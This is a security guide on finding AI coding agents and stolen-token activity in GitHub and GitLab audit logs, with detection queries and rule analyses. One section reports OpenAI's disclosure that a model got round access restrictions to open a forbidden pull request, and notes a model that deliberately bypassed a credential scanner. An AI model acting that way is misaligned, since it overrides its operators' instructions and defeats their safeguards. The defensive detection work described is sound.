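Nothing in GitHub's documentation suggests that the log would label this pull request as an agent's work. GitHub describes its agent fields in connection with Copilot and third-party agents on its own service, and mentions no label for a program that uses a person's token. GitHub receives a valid request from Dana's account. The new session stream would not help, because it covers only Copilot. An undocumented label could still exist, so a security team can check by having the agent open a pull request in a test repository and looking for `actor_is_agent` in the entry.

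GitLab's documentation is more explicit, at least about its own agents. By default, a Duo session runs under a service account, and the event details include the human who started it in fields such as `human_author_username`. But if the session uses a person's own token, GitLab records that person as the author and omits those fields. The event still appears in GitLab's AI audit log, so an analyst can tell that an agent was involved, but a search for agents' service accounts would miss it.

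The table compares the main cases. "None documented" means that the service's documentation mentions no label.

| Agent | Account in the log | Agent label | Record of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot, with the user in a separate field | Yes | Session log, and a stream for some enterprises |
| Copilot CLI on a laptop | Probably the developer | None documented | A stream for some enterprises |
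| Claude Code on a laptop, using its owner's GitHub token | The developer | None documented | None at GitHub |
| GitLab Duo agent | A service account, with the user in the event details | Yes | AI audit events, if stored or streamed |
| Claude Code on a laptop, using its owner's GitLab token | The developer | None documented | Dashboard, if the hooks are installed |

A label can show that an agent from a known service acted for a known user, but a missing label does little to rule out unauthorised activity, because events from stolen tokens and unapproved agents would also be unlabelled.

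### The pull request OpenAI's model was told not to open

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had posted to GitHub against instructions. The agent ran on the long-task model mentioned earlier. During an evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that needed fewer steps.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way around OpenAI's restrictions on outside access, then opened pull request 287 in the contest's public repository. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same restrictions.

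OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. That model found the pull request and used its ideas. An alert on the public posting would have come too late to keep the result private.

OpenAI has not published the log entry or said which account or credential the model used. If the contest's owners had an audit log, it would probably show an ordinary `pull_request.create` event with an account name and a time. If the model used an employee's token, the account name would be the employee's. The repository was not OpenAI's, so the event might not appear in OpenAI's own GitHub log.

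Even a complete log from GitHub would not show that anything was wrong. The contest invited submissions by pull request, and the model submitted a good one in the right place. The pull request was unauthorised only because OpenAI had told the model to use Slack, and that instruction was in the prompt, which GitHub never received.

The agent's own records could show the instruction, when the model read the contest's rules, and the hour it spent looking for a way out. They may also show what the model was trying to do. In a separate incident, a model got past a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so on purpose.

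Before it restored internal access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions rather than each action separately, and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier cases, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only ones of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers and judged the results itself, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work elsewhere. But this kind of monitor can compare an agent's actions with its user's request.

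### How researchers find agents without labels

Researchers who study public repositories cannot see audit logs or prompts, so they look for traces that agents leave in the code and its history. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of these traces from agents' documentation and from repositories that use agents, then counted matches on GitHub in October 2025.

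Some agents leave traces in commit messages and branch names. Claude Code normally adds a `Co-authored-by` line with the address `noreply@anthropic.com` to the commit message, and a search for that address found about 2.7 million matches. Codex gives its branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository, names that begin with `codex/`, and these had about 2.1 million matches. Both counts are approximate and include some false matches. Many agents also read instructions from files with standard names, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which developers often save in the repository.

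The largest study, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), searched three snapshots of World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million public repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other services. The snapshots date from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. The study looked for four kinds of trace: an agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a tag that a tool adds to the developer's name, and a configuration file.

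The number of agent commits researchers find depends heavily on which traces they search for. In the October 2025 snapshot, researchers found 28,154 Claude Code commits by looking for the agent's account as author. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. A company that looks only for agents' accounts could therefore conclude that hardly anyone uses Claude Code when many people do.

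The researchers checked samples by hand to measure how often a match was correct. They report 495 labels, but the sample sizes they list add up to 485. The table gives the share of correct matches, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
| Signature in the commit message | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
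| Tag on the developer's name | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

The figures for message signatures combine several agents, so the error rate for Claude Code alone could be higher or lower. Even if 25% of the matches that the message search added were wrong, roughly 645,000 would be correct, and the account search would still have missed more than 95% of the total. The conclusion that one kind of trace is not enough therefore holds up well, even if the factor of 30 is not exact.

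A search for commit authors named Claude also found people with that name. Other searches missed agents' commits because the search patterns were incomplete. The first pattern for Replit, a coding service with its own agent, matched only four commits in the October snapshot. After the researchers added a second phrase that Replit uses, they found 312,705.

An agent's measured activity also depends on whether researchers count pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a separate collection of pull requests by five agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in their search, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They attribute much of the difference to squash merging, which can remove an agent's name from the final commit.

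### What these traces miss

A developer can turn off Claude Code's co-author line in its settings, and Robbes and colleagues found projects whose instruction files tell the agent never to sign a commit. In more than 40% of the projects where they found signs of agents, none of the signs were in commits. About 20% of projects with agent files kept all of them out of the repository by listing them in `.gitignore`.

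A configuration file does not prove that anyone used the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those projects had at least one commit with a Claude signature. In the rest, developers may have tried the agent once and abandoned it, or used it regularly and removed its signatures. The researchers do not know how many agent commits exist, so they cannot say what share they found.

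*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Agents are clearly common in public code, but the study did not cover private company repositories, where the figure could be quite different.

For a security team, the biggest gap is that an agent that only reads leaves none of these traces, because it creates no commit, branch or file. A search of the code would find no sign of the thief's agent in the first Harrow Freight example. An intruder who did change code could remove the signature or add a false one, because a co-author line is ordinary text.

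### Listing the agents a company already has

These methods work much better for finding employees' agents, because most employees are not trying to hide them. A company can use the methods to build an inventory that lists each agent, who is responsible for it, what it may access and how it logs in. Without an inventory, an analyst who finds an unfamiliar program in the log cannot quickly tell whether it is an intruder or a colleague's new tool.

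The labelled agents are the easiest place to start. On GitHub, an administrator can list recent sessions by agent and check which GitHub Apps the organisation has installed. On GitLab, the dashboard lists Duo agents and any registered agents on laptops. The company can then search its repositories for the rest. In a local copy of a repository, these two commands find many traces of Claude Code and some of other agents:

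```
git log --all -i --grep="noreply@anthropic.com"
git log --all -- CLAUDE.md AGENTS.md .claude .cursor
```

The first command finds commits with Anthropic's address in the message. The `-i` option ignores case, because agents do not always capitalise these lines the same way. The second finds commits that added, changed or removed agent files at the top level of the repository, including files since deleted. The company should also search its pull requests for branch prefixes such as `codex/`, and its `.gitignore` files for the names of agent files.

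Suppose Harrow Freight has 140 repositories and finds the following:

| Agent | Evidence | Repositories | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Labelled log events | 22 | Yes |
| Accounts department's agent | Installed GitHub App | 12 | Yes |
| Claude Code | Agent files, with signed commits in 18 | 31 | No |
| Codex | Branch names in pull requests | 4 | No |
| Cursor | Names in `.gitignore` only | 6 | No |

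The commits in the 18 repositories name the developers who used Claude Code, so the security team can ask them about it. In the other 13 repositories, the team can ask whoever added the files. Cursor may be in use in all six of its repositories or in none. It makes sense to start by asking what people need, because developers who expect punishment can easily turn the signatures off.

Harrow Freight can issue a separate credential for each agent it allows and record the credential's hash in the inventory. A GitHub App is best where the agent supports one. Otherwise, the developer can create a fine-grained token that only the agent uses, limited to the repositories it needs. The token's hash then serves as the company's own label for the agent. If Dana's Claude Code has its own token, the log still names Dana, but the analyst can tell the agent's requests from those of her nightly script.

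This also makes misuse easier to notice. If a token reserved for an agent in two repositories starts listing all 140 repositories, either the agent has gone beyond its task or someone else has the token. An unknown hash does not belong to a registered agent, so the analyst can ask the account's owner what it is.

The search will not find agents that only read code. To find those, the company has to ask its developers, check which programs are on their laptops, or look for unfamiliar credentials and user agents in the log. The company also needs to repeat the search regularly. In projects where Khosravani and Mockus found at least one agent commit, agents' share of commits (leaving out older kinds of bot) rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. At that rate, a list made in spring could be badly out of date by autumn.

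## The campaigns that mapped companies through GitHub's API, 2025 to 2026

A program that only reads repositories leaves no trace in the code, so a company has to look for it in the log. From October 2025, Datadog tracked programs that listed companies' repositories and employees on GitHub. Its findings, published on 8 July 2026, describe several overlapping campaigns by different operators. Most of the requests were for public information. Some operators also tried stolen tokens on private repositories, and in rare cases they gained access.

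The campaigns in Datadog's report were clearly automated, since the operators' tools had version numbers and dozens of accounts sent requests within minutes of each other. But Datadog does not claim that a language model chose any of the requests, and an ordinary script could have made all of them.

### Ghost accounts

Datadog found more than 50 ghost accounts in this activity. They were two to five years old and had been dormant until they began sending API requests to many organisations. Each burst of use typically lasted one to three weeks. Many of the accounts shared a naming pattern, such as `kuku-orb`, `lolo-orb` and `lulu-orb`, or the prefix `amazon-data-`.

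An old account attracts less suspicion than a new one, and a rule that flags new accounts would miss it. The Hacker News, a security news site, wrote that the accounts had been left inactive on purpose. Datadog does not say this, and the operators may instead have bought or hijacked abandoned accounts.

GitHub's request limits are another likely reason for using so many accounts. A user with a token can normally make 5,000 API requests an hour, so 50 accounts could make up to 250,000.

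The accounts collected lists of organisations' public repositories and members, the people those members follow, and the projects they work on. Anyone can read this information, so GitHub returned a 200 status code and logged no failed login. Datadog says that such mapping rarely gives meaningful access by itself. It could still help an attacker choose a target, for example by showing which employees work on the payment system.

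A single request from an unknown account for Harrow Freight's public repositories looks ordinary, since the account may belong to a job applicant or a researcher. Datadog found the campaigns by comparing many accounts and identifying groups that acted in coordination across different companies, with the same unusual user agents. Harrow Freight could not have seen all of this, because its log covers only its own organisation, but it could have noticed several unrelated accounts using the same unusual user agent.

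### Stolen tokens

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Datadog tracked a campaign that used OAuth tokens and personal access tokens belonging to real GitHub users. Datadog says such tokens leak when, for example, their owners post them by accident or an attacker compromises their computers. The operators' tool used the name `GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3` and then `1.4` in late December, and `GitHub-Event-Fetcher/2.2` in January. It ran on servers of 3xK Tech, a hosting company with repeated abuse reports. A search for only the December name would have missed the January activity, but a search for the hosting company's network could have found both.

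The tool listed organisations' repositories, fetched commits and tried to read the commits of private repositories. In one organisation's log, dozens of users' accounts made requests within a few minutes. The attempts on private repositories failed. Datadog does not explain why, but the tokens may have belonged to people without access to them.

One failed request could be a developer's typing mistake. Dozens of unrelated people are unlikely to make the same mistake within minutes, through the same hosting company. A company that keeps its events in a database can look for such a cluster by counting accounts. This query, with invented table and column names, covers ten minutes:

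```sql
SELECT user_agent, org, COUNT(DISTINCT actor) AS accounts
FROM github_events
WHERE action = 'api.request'
  AND event_time >= '2026-01-06 10:00:00'
  AND event_time <  '2026-01-06 10:10:00'
GROUP BY user_agent, org
ORDER BY accounts DESC;
```

Common clients such as `python-requests` will often be near the top, so the analyst should compare each client's count with its usual count. A client name that 30 accounts use today but none used last week deserves attention.

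A client called `repo-dumper` got further, and one organisation's log recorded both clones and API requests to private paths. Datadog describes this as confirmed access, although its summary uses the more cautious phrase "appearing to successfully clone private repositories". Two accounts were responsible, and Datadog already knew both from earlier failed attempts. Monitoring those accounts after they failed would have given a better chance of noticing when they moved from listing repositories to copying them.

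### Datadog's three searches and their gaps

Requests for public data are too common to investigate one by one, so Datadog recommends focusing on successful access to private data. It publishes separate searches for API requests, clones and archive downloads, each of which returns only events that meet all its conditions.

| Text in the search | Where Datadog uses it | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
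| `source:github` | All three searches | Events from GitHub |
| `evt.action:` followed by `api.request`, `git.clone` or `repo.download_zip` | One value in each search | API requests, clones or archive downloads |
| `status_code:2*` | API requests | Successful requests, whose codes start with 2 |
| `public_repo:false` | API requests and archive downloads | Repositories that are not public |
| `repository_public:false` | Clones | Repositories that are not public |
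| `programmatic_access_type:` followed by a list | All three searches | OAuth tokens and both kinds of personal access token |

Datadog notes that its customers' GitHub events appear under the source `github.audit.streaming` or `github-telemetry`. Anyone who copies a search and gets no results should therefore check the source name before concluding that nothing happened.

Datadog's search for API requests leaves out failures, so it would have missed the failed attempts on private repositories in December and January and the earlier failures of the two `repo-dumper` accounts. Harrow Freight could run a second search for 404 responses and count them by account and network. Datadog's search also leaves out the ghost accounts' requests for public data, and it may miss private data read through GraphQL. A GraphQL address does not include a repository's name, so GitHub may leave `public_repo`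 empty for those requests.

Some requests never reach the log. Token Security's *From a ChatGPT Slip to Full GitHub Access* (2026) describes how a company that helps customers find exposed credentials tested a token it had found in an old ChatGPT conversation. One request identified the token's owner, and another listed every repository the owner could reach, with their permissions on each. Neither request appeared in the log stream, even with API request events turned on.

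Token Security concluded that GitHub logs only requests for private and internal repositories. That seems too broad, because Datadog's customers also received events for requests about organisations and users. Token Security's test still suggests that a thief can find out what a stolen token can access without creating a log entry, so the first logged event may be the data theft itself.

The clone search misses `git.fetch` events, so a thief who cloned a repository in June could fetch its latest code in July without appearing in a search of July's clones.

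All three searches also leave out several types of credential. Mitiga's *New GitHub Supply Chain and OAuth Attacks* (2025), a hunting guide from another security company, lists the field values missing from the earlier table of token types. An installation token appears as "GitHub App server-to-server token", an app token that acts for a user as "GitHub App user-to-server token", and an SSH or deploy key as "Public Key (User/Deploy)". The clone search would therefore miss a thief who added an SSH key to a victim's account and used it to clone repositories. Adding the missing types would bring in much more routine activity, because build systems often use installation tokens and deploy keys.

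The archive search probably misses downloads made through GitHub's website. GitHub documents token details only for actions outside the web interface, so a thief who steals a browser session and clicks the download button may leave an event with no token type. Removing the token condition would include these downloads in the results.

An attacker can also take code without a clone or an archive. In its investigation guide, GitHub tells analysts to check whether someone has made a private repository public, transferred it to another owner or created a webhook, which sends data about events to an outside address. Datadog's searches cover none of these actions.

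None of the three searches filters by user agent, network or number of repositories. They return every employee who used a token to reach private code, so they work better as the start of a hunt than as alerts.

### A hunt from a strange user agent to a verdict

In an invented example, Priya, a security analyst at Harrow Freight, reads Datadog's report and hypothesizes that someone is copying private repositories with an employee's stolen token. If so, the log should show a token being used to access private code with a client or from a network that its owner does not normally use, which gives her something specific to search for.

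She runs the search for API requests over the past 14 days and groups the results by user agent. Most belong to tools she knows. These three have the most requests:

| User agent | Accounts | Private repositories | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `harrow-build/4.2` | 1 | 131 | 402,300 |
| `python-requests/2.32.3` | 9 | 64 | 18,200 |
| `RepoReporter/1.1` | 1 | 38 | 1,140 |

Priya has never seen `RepoReporter`, and it resembles `GitHubReporter/2.0`, which is on Datadog's list of suspicious names. She pivots, which means searching for other events that share a value with the suspicious one. She starts with the token's hash.

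The token belongs to Tom, a developer. The `RepoReporter` requests look like a scheduled report. All 1,140 came from the office network at eight in the morning, with three requests for each of 38 repositories on each of ten working days.

But the hash also appears in eleven clones of private repositories, all within two minutes early on Sunday. They came from a hosting company that no Harrow Freight account had used before, and their user agent was `git/2.43.0`. Priya then searches for the IP address and finds that a token belonging to Tom's colleague Aisha cloned two other repositories from it.

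Priya withdraws both tokens' access to the organisation before she calls their owners. *How to Investigate GitHub PAT Compromise*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, also puts containment first. It also recommends temporarily removing the affected user from the organisation, because an administrator may not be able to confirm that a token is gone or that the thief has no others. If Priya had found only the strange user agent, it would have been reasonable to ask Tom first.

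She phones Tom, in case an intruder can read his messages, and asks which programs use the token and where they run. She keeps the question open because a busy person may simply say yes if asked whether the activity was his. Tom says he asked an AI coding assistant to write a tool that reports on open pull requests, and the assistant named it `RepoReporter`. He cloned nothing on Sunday, but he had put the tool in a public repository with a settings file that contained his token and Aisha's. Aisha says she cloned nothing on Sunday either.

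Priya can now conclude that `RepoReporter` is harmless, although Tom handled the tokens carelessly, and that the thirteen clones were unauthorised. A program almost certainly made the clones, since few people would start eleven by hand in two minutes. The log does not show whether that program was a script or an AI agent. Harrow Freight has to replace every working password and key in the thirteen repositories. Wiz also advises searching other systems for signs that the thief has already used them.

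Finally, Priya writes a standing rule that fires when a token clones more than five private repositories within 30 minutes from a network the token has not used before. The rule counts distinct repositories instead of clone events because, according to GitHub's streaming instructions, some events may arrive twice. She does not set an alert for `RepoReporter`, which would find only Tom's report, or for `git/2.43.0`, which would flag ordinary developers.

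Priya tests the rule on the past 90 days. It finds the eleven clones made with Tom's token, but it also flags harmless activity by two new employees and a developer working from a hotel. It misses Aisha's token, which was used to clone only two repositories. Lowering the threshold to one would catch that case, but would also produce alerts for many more people who travel or change their internet provider. Datadog's rule for unusual cloning includes a warning that new staff cause spikes, and Priya adds a similar note for whoever receives her alerts.

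### What a list of suspicious user agents is worth

Searching stored logs for the 25 names on Datadog's list takes a few minutes. A match for `gha-injection-scanner/1.0` deserves an immediate look, and the analyst can use it to identify the account, token and network involved.

Such a list is most useful for searching events from before the report was published, when the operators could not yet have changed their names in response. The names from December 2025 became public in July 2026, so a company needs about six months of stored logs to search for them.

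The list is easy to evade in new events. An exact search for `GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3` misses version 1.4. A search for any version of that name finds both, but misses `GitHub-Event-Fetcher`. Searching for every name that begins with `GitHub` would find all three, along with many legitimate tools.

An operator can also use only common user agents. Wiz investigated a campaign that used employees' stolen personal access tokens against several organisations in May and June 2026. On 15 May, the thief requested repositories' README files with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser. Between 29 and 31 May, the thief cloned a few repositories with `git/2.25.1`. On 1 June, clients at 102 Amazon IP addresses used `git/2.43.0` to clone repositories, up to thousands per organisation, in less than six hours. Wiz infers from the speed and the parallel requests that the thief used automated tools,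 but reports no evidence of AI agents.

None of these user agents is on Datadog's list. Datadog's searches for private API requests and clones don't depend on the client's name, so they would probably have returned the activity, along with the victims' normal work.

The Chrome user agent could still have been a clue when it appeared with a personal access token, because a person who uses GitHub in a browser normally has a browser session. Some browser-based tools may produce the same combination, but searching for it would give an analyst far fewer events to check than searching for Chrome or personal access tokens alone.

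Lists also produce false alarms. Datadog's list includes the name `request`, which the documentation for an old JavaScript library, also called `request`, uses in an example call to GitHub's API. A harmless script based on that example would match. Datadog warns that more employees now use custom or "vibe-coded" tools, which people create by describing what they want to a language model, and that some have names similar to those on its list. For example, a coding assistant could easily name a reporting tool `GitHubMetrics/1.0`, and Datadog's list contains `GitHubMetrics/1.9`.

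A match therefore justifies checking the token and the network, but not blocking the account automatically. A company can give analysts fewer harmless cases to investigate by asking employees to put its name and the tool's purpose in the user agent, for example `harrow-freight-pr-report/1.0`, although an intruder could copy the name.

Many intruders may not disguise their tools' user agents. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz's researchers traced the automated Gheist campaign through its tool's user agent. Searching audit logs for a list of known user agents is worthwhile because it takes little effort, but an empty result does not rule out an intrusion.

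### Where other hunting guides start

Other published guides rely less on user agents. GitHub's guide starts by suggesting searches for large numbers of clones, fetches or API requests from an unknown account or address. Including fetches closes one gap in Datadog's searches. But GitHub's guide gives no thresholds, so each company has to decide what counts as a large number.

Google Cloud describes one rule in detail. The person who wrote it had learned of a group that took over developers' accounts, created new tokens and cloned everything the developers could reach. He created a token and cloned several private repositories to see what the log would contain, then based the rule on the result. It fires when a user gives a fine-grained token access to the organisation's resources and then clones more than five private repositories within 30 minutes.

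Developers who set up new laptops also create tokens and clone repositories, so he narrowed the rule to IP addresses that a commercial database links to VPN services, which hide a user's own address. This removes many false alarms but ties the rule closely to one group's habits. Even the original rule would miss a thief who steals a token that already has access or who creates a classic token. The narrower version could also miss a thief who rents an ordinary cloud server, as the one in Wiz's investigation did. It suits a company that expects that group, but Datadog's broader searches are more suitable for a company that does not know whom it is looking for.

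Mitiga assumes that an intruder is already present. It looks at every event with a token type, including the app tokens and SSH keys that Datadog leaves out, and then searches for unusual downloads or clones. It also looks for newly installed applications and weakened approval rules, which could give an intruder lasting access. This covers more of the ways an intruder could get in, but it produces many more results to read.

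*Hunting in GitHub*, by Turngate, a company that sells log-search software, lists event names and suspicious sequences, none of which depend on the client's user-agent string. In one sequence, someone removes the protection from a branch, pushes code and then restores the protection.

The guide also wrongly recommends counting `repo.access` events to find mass cloning. GitHub uses that event for changes in a repository's visibility, such as making private code public, so an analyst who followed this advice could miss thousands of clones. Before relying on any published rule, a team should perform the action it is meant to detect in a test repository and check that the expected event appears, as Google Cloud's author did.

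Wiz's guide is more useful once a company knows that a thief has a token. After containment, investigators work out the affected user's normal addresses, clients and working hours, then look for activity that doesn't match. The guide also suggests asking the user for their personal GitHub security log, which can contain events missing from the organisation's log, and asking GitHub Support whether it has further records.

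That help may come too late to recover the list of stolen repositories. *Version Control DFIR*, Wiz's companion guide to investigating code-hosting services, describes a thief who used a stolen token to clone repositories in bulk, then used passwords found in them to enter cloud systems. Some of the clone history had already expired, so nobody could establish which repositories the thief had copied, and the victim had to replace credentials across the whole organisation.

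## Datadog's and Elastic's baseline rules, worked through with numbers

Priya found the unauthorised clones because someone had used Tom's token with a client and network not previously seen with it. A first-seen rule automates this check. It records the values that appear during a learning period, such as the user agents that come with each token, and fires when a new one appears. Datadog and Elastic publish such rules for GitHub's audit log, along with rules that count clones or networks. These rules detect a change in how someone uses a credential, but none tests whether the client is an AI agent. Software updates and new laptops also trigger them, so a security team needs to estimate how many alerts to expect and how few may be real.

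### Datadog's rules

Datadog's rule *GitHub personal access token used by previously unseen user agent* keeps a separate list of user agents for each token hash. It builds the list for seven days, then fires when a client uses the token with a user agent not on the list. It covers classic and fine-grained personal access tokens.

According to Datadog's instructions for writing rules, a first-seen rule also adds a new value to its list once it has raised an alert about it. If a thief uses Tom's token with `git/2.43.0` on Sunday and the security team overlooks the alert, the thief can return with the same client on Monday without raising another alert. Datadog's *New Value*, a guide to these rules, adds that the rule removes a value from the list if it has not appeared for a set number of days, up to 30, and then treats it as new.

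Datadog has a separate rule for OAuth tokens, *GitHub OAuth access token compromise*, which counts the networks and user agents that appear with a user's token. The rule's stated goal is to find a token with multiple ASNs and multiple user agents, but the description of its method gives the trigger as more than two ASNs *or* two user agents. An application could meet the looser condition by updating itself a few times, without changing network, so a customer should check the conditions in its own copy of the rule.

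Datadog has narrowed this rule twice. In November 2024 it excluded common public cloud providers. In July 2025 it began grouping networks by the operator's internet domain instead of the ASN's name. A broadband company might run its home and mobile networks under different names but one domain, and a developer who switches between them would now count as staying on one network. The rule also no longer alerts when it has no domain for a network, and it ignores known corporate VPNs.

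These changes probably remove many false alarms, but they also give a thief ways to avoid detection. The thief in Wiz's investigation cloned repositories from 102 Amazon addresses using personal access tokens, which this rule does not cover. The rule could well miss someone who did the same with OAuth tokens.

Datadog's *GitHub anomalous bot git activity* rule covers Git actions by bot accounts. Its description does not give a learning period or define "anomalous". The rule presumably makes some comparison with past activity, because if it alerted on every Git action by a bot, Harrow Freight's build system would set it off all day. Datadog tells analysts to check the country, user agent, IP address and network, then ask the bot's owner whether the activity was expected. The rule would probably miss an agent that uses Dana's token, because her account belongs to a person.

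### Elastic's rules and the missing classic tokens

Elastic's *First Occurrence of User-Agent For a GitHub User* (2023) groups events by user instead of by token. Each time it runs, it looks for a user agent that the user has not used in the last 14 days. It applies to any type of credential. Elastic gives it low severity and classes it as a building-block rule, whose alerts mainly feed other rules.

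Elastic's *High Number of Cloned GitHub Repos From PAT* has no learning period. It counts how many different private repositories a client clones with the same token in a short time. An older edition, from 2023, gives the threshold as ten repositories in a search of the last six minutes.

Despite its title, the clone rule does omit classic personal access tokens. Its query accepts only "OAuth access token" and "Fine-grained personal access token", and GitHub records classic tokens as a separate type. The older edition, from December 2024, has the same filter. So do Elastic's *First Occurrence of User Agent For a GitHub Personal Access Token (PAT)* and Elastic's *First Occurrence of Personal Access Token (PAT) Use For a GitHub User* (2023), which looks for a token that is new to its user. A company that allows classic tokens should copy these rules and extend the filter:

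```
github.programmatic_access_type:("OAuth access token" or
  "Fine-grained personal access token" or
  "Personal access token (classic)")
```

A newer rule, Elastic's *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* (2025), partly fills the gap. It fires when one user makes 25 clones in about nine minutes, whatever the credential. It counts clone events, so a build system that clones one repository 25 times in that window would also trigger it. A thief who made one clone a minute could copy all 140 of Harrow Freight's repositories in two hours and twenty minutes without reaching either clone rule's threshold.

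Elastic also watches GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. Workflows can push code under the account name `github-actions[bot]`, and *GitHub Actions Unusual Bot Push to Repository* (2025) fires when that account pushes to a repository it has not pushed to in the last seven days. The push may come from malicious code in a workflow that is changing the repository, for example by adding its own workflow, or from an ordinary workflow that corrects formatting or updates a version number. A workflow that prepares a release every two weeks would trigger an alert each time.

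The noisiest of these rules may be Elastic's *Github Activity on a Private Repository from an Unusual IP* (2025). It matches any pair of IP address and private repository that has not appeared in the previous seven days. A developer who works in ten private repositories and whose home IP address changes will create ten new pairs.

The table applies the rules to the theft of Tom's token, when someone cloned eleven private repositories in two minutes. It assumes that the rules had finished learning and that Tom regularly uses `git/2.43.0` with another credential.

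| Rule | If the token is classic | If it is fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog: new user agent for a token | Fires | Fires |
| Elastic: new user agent for a token | Silent | Fires |
| Elastic: new user agent for a user | Silent | Silent |
| Elastic: private clones with one token | Silent | Probably fires |
| Elastic: all clones by one user | Silent | Silent |
| Elastic: new address for a private repository | Fires | Fires |

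The clone rule would probably fire on the eleven clones, but it might not if they were split between two successive searches. Neither clone rule would fire on the two clones made with Aisha's token, but a rule that compares the user agents seen with each token could.

### What to group by

Grouping by token makes unusual activity easier to detect than grouping by user does. Tom uses Git every day, so the thief's `git/2.43.0` wouldn't stand out in a list of user agents for his whole account, but it would in a list for a token that only his reporting tool uses.

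The disadvantage is that every new token starts without a history. A thief who takes over Tom's account could create a token and use it with any client. Datadog's guide does not explain whether a token created after the rule starts gets its own seven-day learning period. If it does, the thief has a week without alerts from this rule. Otherwise, every employee's new token may cause an alert on first use. A team can find out by creating a token and making one request. Elastic's rule for tokens that are new to a user covers this gap, once the company has added classic tokens to the rule.

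Installation tokens cannot have a useful baseline of their own, because they expire after an hour and each replacement has a new hash. An app that runs continuously uses at least 168 tokens in seven days, and none lasts long enough to complete the learning period. In April 2026 GitHub began introducing a token format that includes the app's ID, but this does not help because the log contains only the hash.

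The alternative is to group by the app's account name, which stays the same when the token changes. This shortened example of an Elastic rule fires when an app clones a repository that it has not cloned in the last 30 days:

```json
{
  "type": "new_terms",
  "query": "event.action:\"git.clone\" and github.programmatic_access_type:\"GitHub App server-to-server token\"",
  "new_terms_fields": ["user.name", "github.repo"],
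  "history_window_start": "now-30d"
}
```

This rule could have flagged the accounts department's approved agent when it searched for a database password, if the agent cloned a repository it did not normally use. The same approach works for an app that acts for a user with tokens that last eight hours, if the rule groups events by that user's account.

Grouping by app is less effective when one app does many jobs. Its list of normal repositories and clients becomes long, and a thief who obtains a token can use anything on the list without triggering an alert. Adding the user agent as another field makes the comparison stricter, but an app with 12 repositories and three clients then has 36 possible combinations, each of which may cause an alert the first time it appears. Elastic's first-seen rules can combine up to three fields, according to its guide *New terms rules*.

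### How long to learn

A short learning period makes ordinary but infrequent activity look new. Elastic warns that windows of one to seven days may produce more false alarms for this reason. It describes 14 days as a balance between coverage and the computing required, while a draft of its guide suggests 30 to 90 days for finding truly rare events. The draft also recommends starting with a longer window and shortening it once the team knows its data.

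If a script uses its token only on the first of each month, a rule with a 14-day window treats its user agent as new every time. Datadog's maximum window of 30 days is also too short after a 31-day month. Harrow Freight could use a 90-day window in Elastic, or keep Datadog's shorter window and list the script as an exception.

A rule with a long lookback period may still treat a value that was normal in June as normal in August. It may therefore not alert when Dana resumes using a tool after two months, even though that might deserve a look.

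### Whether to strip version numbers

A first-seen rule treats an update from `git/2.43.0` to `git/2.44.0` as a new client. A company can avoid these alerts by removing version numbers before comparing, which reduces both strings to `git`. The pattern that removes them needs testing on real entries, because some strings have extra text, such as the build number that Apple's edition of Git adds in brackets.

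Stripping versions also hides a thief who uses the same program as the token's owner, such as the `python-requests` library in Dana's case. A compromise is to ignore upgrades but alert on a version older than the last one seen, since people rarely downgrade. A developer who switches between an old laptop and a new one would still cause false alarms.

Another Datadog method measures how similar two values are instead of requiring an exact match. Datadog's *Content Anomaly* explains that the method splits each value into words, then divides the number of words the two values share by the total number of distinct words across them. By default, a new value counts as normal if it is at least 70% similar to one the rule has already recorded.

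This method works poorly for short user agents. If the rule ignores punctuation and treats a version number as one word, `git/2.43.0` and `git/2.44.0` share one word out of three, which makes them 33% similar. Datadog's lowest permitted threshold is 35%, so the rule would flag the update even at that setting. A typical Chrome user agent has about 15 different words, and changing only its version gives 14 shared words out of 16, or 88%. The method therefore suits browsers, but stripping versions is better for Git and most scripts.

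### New staff and new tools

A new employee has no history, so first-seen rules fire on everything they use. If Harrow Freight hires 20 people in a month and each uses three clients, a rule that groups by user may produce 60 alerts. Elastic's draft guide recommends exceptions for expected new employees. It makes sense for these exceptions to end after two weeks and to leave the clone rules active, because someone can steal a new employee's token too.

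Rules that look for unusual volumes have the opposite problem. Datadog notes that its anomaly detection raises no alert the first time a user or address appears, because there is no past activity to compare against. A thief with a newly created account or token could therefore avoid an alert.

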